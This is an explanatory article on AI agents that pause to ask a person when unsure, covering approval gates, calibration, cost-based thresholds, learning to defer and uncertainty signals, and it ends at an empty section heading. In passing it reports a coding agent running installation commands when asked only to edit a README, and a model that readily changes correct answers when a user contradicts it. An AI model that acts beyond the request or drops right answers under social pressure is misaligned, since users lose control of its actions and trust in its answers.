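# AI systems that call on a person when they are unsure, and the person as a callable tool

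## What does it mean for a system to call on a person when it is unsure?

Some AI systems work on a task alone until they reach a step they seem too likely to get wrong, then stop and ask a person. Engineers can build this pause in several ways or leave it out. An invented example shows how the designs differ. A manager types to an AI office assistant, "Send the quarterly report to Sam." The address book lists Sam Patel, who works in accounts, and Sam Lindgren, who works for an outside supplier.

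Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to e-mail the quarterly report to Sam, and there is more than one Sam. An assistant built never to stop picks one, probably Sam Patel, and sends the report. Another asks the manager which Sam to use and sends the report once it has the answer. This is a clarification question, a request for information about what the user wants, after which the system carries on. A third assistant hands over the job, and the manager chooses the address and sends the e-mail. Handing the whole decision to a person is called deferral. A fourth may be quite sure that the manager means Patel but still wait, because the company requires someone's consent before any e-mail goes out. A fixed rule like this, which applies however confident the system is, is called an approval gate. The last assistant searches past mail instead of asking anyone, finds that the previous six quarterly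 reports went to Patel, and sends this one to Patel too.

All of these can end with the report in Patel's inbox, but their results differ if the manager meant Lindgren. The guess is then wrong, and so is the inference from past mail, because this time the manager is departing from habit. The clarification question and the deferral both catch the mistake, while the approval gate catches it only if the manager reads the address before clicking.

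### Agents, confidence and thresholds

The assistant in the example is an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs (here a send-mail function, with an address and an attachment), and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model. Some designers add the person to the list of functions the model can call.

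A call on a person is a pause that the system itself starts to get information, a judgement or permission from a human. Many systems do this when their confidence, a number meant to reflect the chance that an answer or action is right, falls below a set threshold. If an assistant is 70 percent confident that a report should go to Patel, it asks when the threshold is 80 percent and sends the report when the threshold is 60 percent. The right threshold depends on how much harm a misdirected report would do compared with an interruption.

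*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) describes a commercial version, a chatbot from the workflow software company ServiceNow that assigns a confidence score to its interpretation of what a customer wants. When the score drops below a configured threshold, typically around 60 percent, the chatbot starts a fallback routine or transfers the conversation, with its transcript, to a human. The chatbot will probably keep a conversation in which a technician reports an error code, but transfer one in which the technician describes a grinding noise from the housing.

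*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that deferring to a person can help most before an agent commits to an action, and less as side effects accumulate. For example, once Lindgren has opened the report, the manager's answer comes too late to prevent that.

### Calibration

How well a threshold works depends on calibration, the match between the assistant's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the assistant states 80 percent confidence on a hundred e-mails and chooses the right recipient for about eighty of them, it is calibrated at that level. If it chooses correctly for only fifty-five, it is overconfident, and a manager who set the threshold at 75 percent and expected about twenty misdirected e-mails gets forty-five. An assistant can also be underconfident. If it states 70 percent confidence on a hundred e-mails but would be right on ninety-five, the same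 threshold makes it stop and ask about all of them, and ninety-five of its questions are needless.

Calibration is separate from accuracy and is a property of many predictions taken together. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An assistant like that would ask about every e-mail or about none, whatever the threshold. To ask selectively, a system also needs scores that are generally higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

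Current models differ a good deal on this. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put several of them through the same chart-reading quiz, with 102 scored answers each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 97.9 on average and got 97.1 percent right. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8 and got 84.3 percent right, so nothing in the average confidence would warn a user which of the two to double-check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was exactly as accurate as OpenAI's model but stated only 89.3. (Matching averages are a weak test of calibration, since scores that are too high and too low can cancel out.)

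In research mathematics, one model greatly overestimated what it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to settle. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and had been open when the model made its forecasts. Its mean forecast for these was 61.7 percent, but it solved nine (10.3 percent).

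| Stated confidence | Problems | Mean stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Part of the gap may come from how the list was made, since a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will also keep those it overrates. Even so, a rule to call a person whenever the forecast fell below 50 percent would have produced no calls, although the model failed nine times in ten. The scores were more useful for ranking the problems than as probabilities. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. Such scores can still be used to decide when to call a person, provided that someone sets the threshold from past results instead of taking the percentages at face value.

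Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in commercial models across a range of tasks. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. With one fixed confidence threshold, such a system would ask a person too rarely on hard tasks and too often on easy ones it could have handled alone. Buyers will have trouble checking for this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families.

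### Who starts the pause, and why

Low confidence is one of several reasons a human may be brought into the work. In that case, the system itself pauses because it is unsure. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, includes an example in which the agent stops to confirm which workflow the user prefers and offers a set of options.

An approval gate makes the system pause because of a rule set in advance. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes a gate that would apply in the example of the two Sams, because by default Claude asks for approval each time before it sends, answers or forwards an e-mail. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and gives sending an e-mail as an example of an action that may need extra review. The usual reason for a gate is that the action is hard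 to undo. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including e-mails and purchases, and reserves clarification for when the agent has low confidence in its reading of the user's intent. Sending the report to Sam could meet both conditions, so the manager would answer one question about which Sam is meant and another about whether to send it.

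A gate covers confident mistakes, which a threshold necessarily misses. That protection weakens if software decides when the gate applies. In "Auto mode", Claude can send e-mails without approval unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

An interruption starts with the person. The system doesn't have to be unsure, but someone has to be watching. In another *SWE-chat* session, a user asked an agent to update a README file (a project's introductory notes), and the agent began running installation commands. The user cut in and repeated the request word for word. In Anthropic's study, newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5 percent of turns and more experienced users in about 9 percent, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction. The manager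 in the example also interrupts, pressing stop after spotting Lindgren's address in the draft.

A system that uses passive inference learns what a person wants from behaviour or signals, without pausing to ask. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), classes such signals as implicit feedback. Examples include clicks, purchases and the way a user moves a control slider. These signals are easy to collect without bothering anyone, but they are ambiguous. Six reports sent to Patel may mean that Patel always gets the report, or that the supplier didn't need it until this quarter.

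One product can combine several of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page describes a service, since withdrawn, that paused for clarification and asked users to confirm high-impact actions. It also required them to supervise its work on certain websites and let them interrupt at any point.

### The phrase "human in the loop"

Writers on AI use "human in the loop" for all four arrangements. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical definition that requires only human input in the decision process "at some level", and calls it too vague to mean much. The manager's old e-mails would meet that definition. It also has to cover the different roles in the survey by Zou and colleagues: giving an agent login details, rating or correcting its output, and stopping it.

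Narrower definitions of "human in the loop" conflict. Wulf and colleagues reserve the term for a system that escalates when it is unsure, and call mandatory approval "human-in-command". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat mandatory approval as the central case of "human in the loop". They say a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process runs by default but the person can intervene.

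When a system calls on a person because its confidence is low, the arrangement fits neither of Baum and Laux's definitions well. The system needs the person's decision to proceed on the cases it refers, but the person has no part in the rest, and the system's own confidence score determines which cases are referred. The loose phrase "human in the loop" obscures that difference, which is one reason Wilson and colleagues object to the comfort people take from it. Anthropic estimates that 73 percent of the tool calls sampled in its study had a human in the loop in some way, but it is hard to tell how much protection that provides without knowing how the human was involved.

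### What a call can ask for

The assistant might ask the manager for a fact ("Which Sam did you mean?"), a judgement (whether the report is fit for a supplier to read) or permission (whether it may send the e-mail now).

Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops give a rough idea of how often it seeks judgement, facts or authority from a person. Claude itself sorted the reasons, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is mostly a matter of judgement. Another 21 percent of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results and 13 percent were to clarify vague requests, both of which seek facts. Approval before an action accounted for 11 percent. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12 percent, and these seek both information and authority, because a password is information that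 also gives the agent access. An agent that lacks a password can stop without being unsure of anything.

The assistant can sometimes find a fact without asking a person. It can look up Patel's department, for example, but not what the manager had in mind. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes these cases because retrieval cannot settle an intent that the user left open, while asking users for facts they may not know wastes their patience.

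When a system asks for a judgement, the value of the answer depends on who gives it. Research on "learning to defer" deals with this problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the field to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained a predictor together with a rule for passing cases to a human expert. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows a limit of passing on the whole case, using the example of a medical system that reads vital signs and a doctor who can also take the patient's spoken history. If the system can only decide or defer, its expected accuracy on any one patient cannot exceed that of the more accurate of the two. A model that asks the doctor for the history and combines it with the vital signs can do better than either. Combining information can also help in the office, where the manager knows which Sam the report is for and the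 assistant may have a staff notice the manager has forgotten, saying that Patel left accounts last week.

Permission differs from both because only someone with the right authority can give it, however much anyone else knows. It also doesn't have to convey any information. If the manager approves the e-mail without reading the address, the assistant has followed the rule, but the report still goes to the wrong Sam.

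## When is a question worth its cost?

An assistant should ask when the errors its question is likely to prevent cost more than the interruption. Suppose it is about to send the quarterly report to Patel, and it is right with probability p. Sending the report to the wrong Sam costs L, a question costs c in someone's time and patience, and the person who answers is right with probability h. If the assistant acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and follows the answer, the cost c is certain, and the person may still be wrong, which adds (1 − h)L. The assistant should therefore act alone when

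(1 − p)L < c + (1 − h)L

This rearranges to p > h − c/L. The threshold is the person's accuracy minus the ratio of the cost of a question to the cost of an error.

Suppose a misdirected report counts as a loss of 100 and a question as a loss of 5. If the person is always right, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 95 percent confident. That threshold falls to 90 percent if the person is right 95 percent of the time, and to 75 percent if the person is right 80 percent of the time. An assistant that is 85 percent confident should therefore ask a manager who is right 95 percent of the time, but not a temp who is right 80 percent of the time.

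| Cost of an error (a question costs 5) | Person always right | Right 95% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.795 |

The right threshold therefore depends on who will answer as well as on the machine, and it should change when someone else comes on duty. As errors get more serious, the threshold approaches the person's own accuracy, because the burden of asking then hardly matters and the choice comes down to who is more likely to be right. Even when an error would be catastrophic, the system should not hand the decision to someone more likely to get it wrong.

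### Chow and Horvitz

The rule for when to ask a person who is always right comes from C. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), Chow's 1970 paper set a penalty for declining to answer and gave the best strategy for a machine that knows the true probabilities. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is above 1 − c.

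*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no case where the cost of declining, c, is 0.2. The machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. It doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96, since both lead to the same decision. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that when two answers are equally likely, declining is never worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 or more, because a random guess costs no more than that on average. Poor estimates do more damage near the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

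*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, compared the expected utility of acting, asking the user and doing nothing. His test program, LookOut, looked for e-mails about meetings and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Each option had one utility if the user wanted help and another if not, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility.

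An example with invented values shows how this produces two thresholds. If the right choice between acting and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong choice 0, and a question 0.8 either way, then doing nothing is best when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.2, acting is best above 0.8, and asking is best in between. These thresholds match Chow's numbers. Horvitz's method also lets a question's value depend on whether the user wants help. LookOut could ask its questions through an animated character that spoke aloud. If that lowers the value of an unneeded question to 0.6 while a needed one stays at 0.8, asking is best only between 0.33 and 0.75.

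The values also change during the day, since an unwanted calendar window bothers people more when they are concentrating on other work. Horvitz also found that users wanted more time with longer messages before the program offered help.

### The expected value of information

The cost rule assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the system will follow whatever answer it gets. The expected value of information needs neither assumption. It is the expected result of taking the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected result of the best action now. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites versions of the idea by Schlaifer in 1959, Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961, and Howard in 1967. Howard defined the value as the most one should pay for the answer.

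Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure that the manager means Patel. If either mistake would mean a loss of 100, sending the report to Patel now has an expected loss of 30. The manager's answer would remove that loss, so it is worth 30, far more than the 5 lost by asking.

In practice the two mistakes are unlikely to be equally bad. If a report meant for Patel goes to Lindgren, the company's figures leak to a supplier, and the loss is still 100. If a report meant for Lindgren goes to Patel, someone has to forward it, a loss of perhaps 10. When the assistant is 70 percent sure that the manager means Patel, sending the report to Patel has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. That is less than the loss from asking, so the assistant should go ahead. When it is 90 percent sure that the manager means Lindgren, sending the report to Lindgren has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and sending it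 to Patel has one of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The answer is now worth 9, which is more than the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask. A rule that asks whenever confidence is below a fixed threshold can't make the assistant ask at 90 percent confidence but not at 70.

An answer can also be worth nothing. Suppose again that either mistake carries a loss of 100, and that the assistant is 85 percent sure of Patel and can ask a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time. If the colleague names Lindgren, Patel is still more likely to be correct (0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 against 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, if their mistakes are independent). The report goes to Patel whatever the colleague answers, so asking is pointless. Deferring to the colleague would do harm, because it would raise the expected loss from 15 to 20. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the difference between asking and deferring in a system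 that can ask an expert and then correct the answer instead of adopting it unchanged.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on the same principle. An agent has to make a plan from a brief and a set of records, while a human operator has notes containing facts that appear in neither. Each task is an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan could be if a given fact stayed unknown. The benchmark also includes facts that make no difference to the plan, as controls.

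Few real tasks come with a solver, so a language model has to supply the estimates itself. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models assigned probabilities to what a user might want, predicted the answers to each possible question, and asked only when the expected gain exceeded a fixed penalty per question. One test was a game of 20 Questions that mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease from real doctor-patient chats, worth 10. The table compares this method, run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), with the best of several rival policies, which the researchers tuned separately for each penalty.

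| Price per question | Best tuned rival | Its score | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best threshold fell as the cost of a question rose, as the cost rule predicts. A designer who set it to 0.9 when the cost was low would have had to lower it as the cost rose. The value-of-information method adjusted without tuning and performed best at the three lower costs. At the highest cost it did worse than a system that never asked, so its questions were not worth asking. Inaccurate probabilities may be the reason, since Dong and colleagues found the models less well calibrated on diagnosis, where the stakes were ten times higher.

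The user may also be able to correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in the value of acting. Its system predicts the correction a user would make and what it would learn from it. When simulated users could correct its answers, the system asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications even when corrections were counted. On cooking tasks without such corrections, it asked about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, yet satisfied 56 to 59 percent of a simulated user's preferences, against 44 percent for that model. On a question-answering test, a variant that chose questions by how much uncertainty they removed was nearly as accurate but asked more, because some uncertainty doesn't affect the answer. For the two Sams, a correction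 is easy if the report has gone to Patel by mistake and nearly useless once Lindgren has read it.

### Selective prediction

An organisation with thousands of cases may care less about any one question than about the share of the work its staff must do. In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases in which it is most confident, and the share it answers is called its coverage. Each confidence threshold gives a coverage and an error rate on the answered cases, and these points form a curve. In Khaitan and colleagues' test of open conjectures, the model failed on 90 percent of problems at full coverage. With a threshold of 75 percent, it would have answered 20 percent of the problems and failed on 76 percent of those.

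Chow worked out how many errors each further refusal prevents. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that on a curve of total errors against refusals, the slope at any point equals the chance of error at which the system starts to decline. If a system declines every case with at least a 20 percent chance of error, declining 100 more cases just below that threshold prevents about 20 errors. Once it declines every case with at least a 5 percent chance, another 100 refusals prevent only about five errors but take a person just as much time.

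A company can choose a balance between accuracy and the share of cases its system answers without estimating what an error or a question costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* analyses two ways to do this. The company can set a minimum accuracy and let the system answer as many cases as it can at that level, or set a minimum share of cases the system must answer and make those answers as accurate as possible.

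### Learning to defer

Selective prediction does not account for what happens to the withheld cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide itself, even though it is unsure.

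Learning to defer trains a model on the errors of the whole system, counting the model's error when it answers and the human's error when it passes a case on. If the human is equally reliable on every case, this reduces to Chow's fixed penalty for declining to answer.

Madras and colleagues tested a system that learns which cases to pass to a person, using records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. A second model stood in for the person. It had extra information, but the researchers flipped 30 percent of its predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the system's own model. The system learned to send the simulated human more cases of older defendants and fewer of younger ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone.

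Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when questions are free, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the model's best answer is. This is the cost rule with c = 0, except that p and h now vary from case to case. To learn the rule, they added a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and rewarded that output in training on cases the expert had got right.

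A classifier that is small or has little training data can't learn everything. Training it together with the handover rule helps because it can then concentrate on the cases that the expert handles poorly. In one test, the simulated expert was perfect on five of ten kinds of image and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 62.3 percent for a method that trained a classifier and a model of the expert separately and then compared their confidence.

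Another test used real people's labels to simulate an average annotator, who was right on 95.2 percent of images.

| | Joint training | Separate confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of model and person together | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Share the model handled alone | 51.7% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy on that share | 99.2% | 96.1% |

Joint training was more accurate than the separate method, but it sent 48 of every 100 images to the person, compared with 21. At the costs used above, 100 for an error and 5 for a question, the total per 100 images was about 613 for joint training and 594 for the separate method. The extra questions cost more than the errors they prevented. Mozannar and Sontag trained the joint method here without a cost for questions, and they note that one is easy to add, so this result isn't a fault in the method. But accuracy figures alone aren't enough to decide which system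 is better.

Handing cases over to a person can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured the gap between African-American English tweets and other tweets in how often they were wrongly flagged. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.449 when the separate method combined the two.

Later work made the approach easier to apply. Verma and Nalisnick's *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) proposed another training objective, designed to produce calibrated estimates. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended the method to a choice among several people. Other papers tried to reduce the number of human decisions needed for training. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) has the system select which cases a person should label, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025)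 accounts for both the cost and the benefit of consulting experts during training.

### Two thresholds and a review budget

Many companies decide how many questions to ask based on how many reviewers they have, rather than on a price per question. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) addresses this situation for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two database records describe the same person. The system accepts every case that scores above an upper threshold, rejects every case below a lower one, and sends those in between to a reviewer. The procedure searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within a limit on the number of reviews.

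If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, the best cases to review are those that score closest to 0.5. Without review, the system is wrong on half of the cases that score 0.5 and one in ten of those that score 0.9. F1 combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches that the system finds. If the aim is a high F1, the range worth reviewing may not be centred on 0.5, because the best single cut-off for F1 is at or below 0.5.

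Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with 900 pairs of thresholds and 100 runs for each pair. When the scores clustered evenly near 0 and 1, the best F1 with a fifth of the cases under review was about 0.93. More review raised F1 by less and less. The share of claimed matches that were correct rose sharply with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while the share of true matches found rose more slowly. A system with less confident scores needed much more review to do as well.

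They then applied the procedure to scores from their company's own record-matching system. F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of pairs reviewed and close to 0.99 with fewer than 5 percent, so the additional reviews raised F1 by roughly half a percentage point. But they had no correct answers to check against, so they computed F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated. An overconfident system would get the same high F1 under that assumption.

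The procedure also assumes that reviewers never err. With the figures used above, a perfect reviewer is worth consulting whenever the score is between 0.05 and 0.95. If the reviewer is right only 95 percent of the time, the score must be between 0.10 and 0.90.

### When the costs are unknown

Hardly anyone knows these numbers in advance. A company can't easily estimate how much damage a leaked report would do, or how often its managers are right about a particular kind of case. Even the burden of a question is simplified. Dong and colleagues treat it as the same for every question and acknowledge that real mental effort is harder to model. When several agents share one person, the burden also depends on who else is waiting.

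A wrong estimate of the cost of an error can matter less than a wrong estimate of how often the person is right. In the formula h − c/L, if the person is always right and a question costs 5, doubling the cost of an error from 100 to 200 moves the threshold only from 0.95 to 0.975, and halving it moves the threshold to 0.90. A mistake about the person's accuracy moves the threshold by the full amount of the mistake. A company that believes its staff are right 95 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80, will set the threshold at 0.90 instead of 0.75, and the system will refer cases that it would have handled better alone. So a company that can measure only one thing should probably test how often its people are right, especially where errors are expensive. Designers often skip this step. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (Huang, Deng and colleagues,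 2025) observes that methods that use human feedback to help a model assume the feedback is always accurate.

Another response is to let people set the threshold directly, as LookOut's users could. Horvitz points out that this choice still implies a set of values. Someone who picks 0.95 and assumes the person asked is always right has treated a question as one-twentieth as bad as an error. A review budget or an accuracy target also implies such a ratio, so it's worth calculating it and checking whether anyone would defend it.

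*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) learns a threshold for each class by requiring the rejected cases to show a kind of randomness, without using costs or targets. This may suit a classifier whose rejected cases are close to guesswork, but it doesn't account for how much an error matters.

A system can also learn the numbers as it works, but its own decisions limit what it finds out. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system never sees the correct answer when it accepts the language model's response, so it can learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence only from the cases it refers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the experts' answers and costs change over time, and its system also sees only the result of the option it chose. An overconfident system that rarely asks will therefore get little evidence that it is overconfident,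 unless someone makes it refer some cases it would have handled alone. The problem is smaller where people are likely to notice mistakes anyway. Lindgren may well write back to ask why the report came to him, but a misread X-ray can go unnoticed for years.

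## How does a system tell that it is unsure?

Every rule for when to ask a person needs an estimate of how likely the system's answer is to be right. A language model doesn't automatically produce this estimate, so engineers have to derive it from sources such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (words or parts of words) as it writes, the model's own statement of confidence, or the input.

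### Probabilities of the output tokens

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it is about to write a surname, and "Patel" has a probability of 0.7 and "Lindgren" has 0.3, software can take 0.7 as the confidence. For a longer output, the software can average the token probabilities or compute the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread across many tokens.

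Using a model's probabilities to measure its confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies selling access to leading models often don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on wording. If an assistant could correctly identify the same person as "Sam Patel" or "Patel in accounts", it splits its probability between the two answers, so its confidence comes out too low.

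### Asking the model about its answer

A system can also ask the model to state how sure it is, as a percentage or in words from "very low" to "very high". This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the reply is itself generated text. A model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which may have little to do with how often the model is right.

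In a method called P(True), the system shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true". This requires a second, short run of the model and access to its token probabilities.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared P(True) with percentages and words on six open-weight models. The models rated every option, including the wrong ones, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The measure was expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the error was 0.11 with P(True), 0.41 with percentages and 0.45 with words. P(True) had the lowest error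 on five of the six models, but on the smallest Gemma model all three methods had errors above 0.5.

The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, average confidence fell by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words, and calibration improved. A simple correction is for the assistant's software to present "Sam Patel" to the model as the user's suggestion, and ask whether it is right, before sending the report.

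Challenging the model is riskier, because a manager who tells the assistant it is wrong may change its answer without giving it any new information. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, but was extremely susceptible to a user who contradicted it.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The system can run the same request several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. This method doesn't need access to token probabilities, and it works even when the wording varies if the software groups answers with the same meaning. But ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, and an agent has to compare its planned actions before taking any of them, because it can't test an action such as sending an e-mail by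 actually doing it ten times.

Repetition doesn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten runs overlook the notice that Patel has left accounts, they will agree on Patel. Models from other companies may overlook it too. Sánchez gave models from six companies the same document-search tasks and found that they tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between two models' failures was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional regrading, where 0 would mean that one model's failures didn't help predict another's.

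### Length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to write more when they are likely to be wrong. The system in *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) therefore refers a question to a human expert when the model's output exceeds a set number of tokens. To refer 10 percent of questions, the designer sets the limit at the length that 10 percent of outputs exceed.

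Zellinger and Thomson tested the system on 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. With Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, referring 7.5 percent of the questions to an expert cut the error rate on the rest from 2.8 percent to below 1 percent. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from about 6 percent to 3 percent, but only when the expert took 20 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve. They suspect that OpenAI's tuning of the reasoning process has weakened the link between reasoning length and error, so designers would have to test this signal on each new model.

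The expert received 7.5 of every 100 questions, and Qwen3 would have got about two of those wrong, so most of the calls were unnecessary. With the earlier penalties of 100 for an error and 5 for a question, the calls are worthwhile only if the expert is right on more than about three-quarters of these hard questions. Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert is always right and answers instantly, though they warn that people may struggle with the same questions as the model.

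Reasoning is also slow. Qwen3 took an average of 126 seconds per question, so Zellinger and Thomson had a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, try each question first. Llama took 12 seconds but got 31 percent of the questions wrong. The system compares Llama's P(True) score with two thresholds. It returns Llama's answer if the score is high, passes the question to the reasoning model if the score is in the middle, and sends it straight to the expert if the score is low, which the paper's title calls "fail fast".

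When Llama dealt with 60 percent of the questions without the reasoning model, average response times fell by 37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 38 percent for Qwen3. These savings were smaller than simple averages would suggest. With half the questions kept from DeepSeek R1, for example, times fell by 26 percent instead of the expected 36 percent, because the questions that still reached R1 were harder and took it longer. The faster system was also less accurate. At the 60 percent setting, with the expert taking between 0 and 20 percent of questions, it got an average of 91 percent of the rest right, compared with 94 percent for DeepSeek R1 alone with no expert.

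### Inputs unlike the training data

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the data the model learned from, without considering the answer. Researchers call inputs unlike that data "out-of-distribution". *GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to agents that operate phones and computers through the screen.

The agent's network represents each screenshot and instruction as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. GEM averages the training embeddings, measures each one's distance from that average, and fits several bell curves to the distances. A new input counts as familiar if its distance is within a set number of standard deviations of the middle of any curve. Otherwise, the agent stops and notifies the user.

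The main test used an agent trained on AITZ, a collection of tasks in more than 70 Android apps, and measured how well GEM distinguished AITZ screens from those of eight other datasets. GEM was 97 to 100 percent accurate for seven of them and 90 percent for the eighth. It added 0.05 seconds to a step that took 0.77 seconds. Output probabilities were nearly useless for distinguishing the datasets, since a threshold that accepted 95 percent of inputs from AITZ also accepted 85 to 94 percent of those from the other datasets.

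These figures measure how well GEM recognises where a screen came from, not how well it predicts when the agent will fail. In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base model on AITZ, and it got only 55 percent of steps right on AITZ's own test tasks. GEM is built to treat such screens as familiar, so it would let most of those errors through. It can still be useful when the inputs are mixed. On a combination of AITZ and unfamiliar tasks, sending the flagged steps to GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, rather than to a person, raised the share of correct steps from 49 to 59 percent.

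### A confidence score trained into the agent

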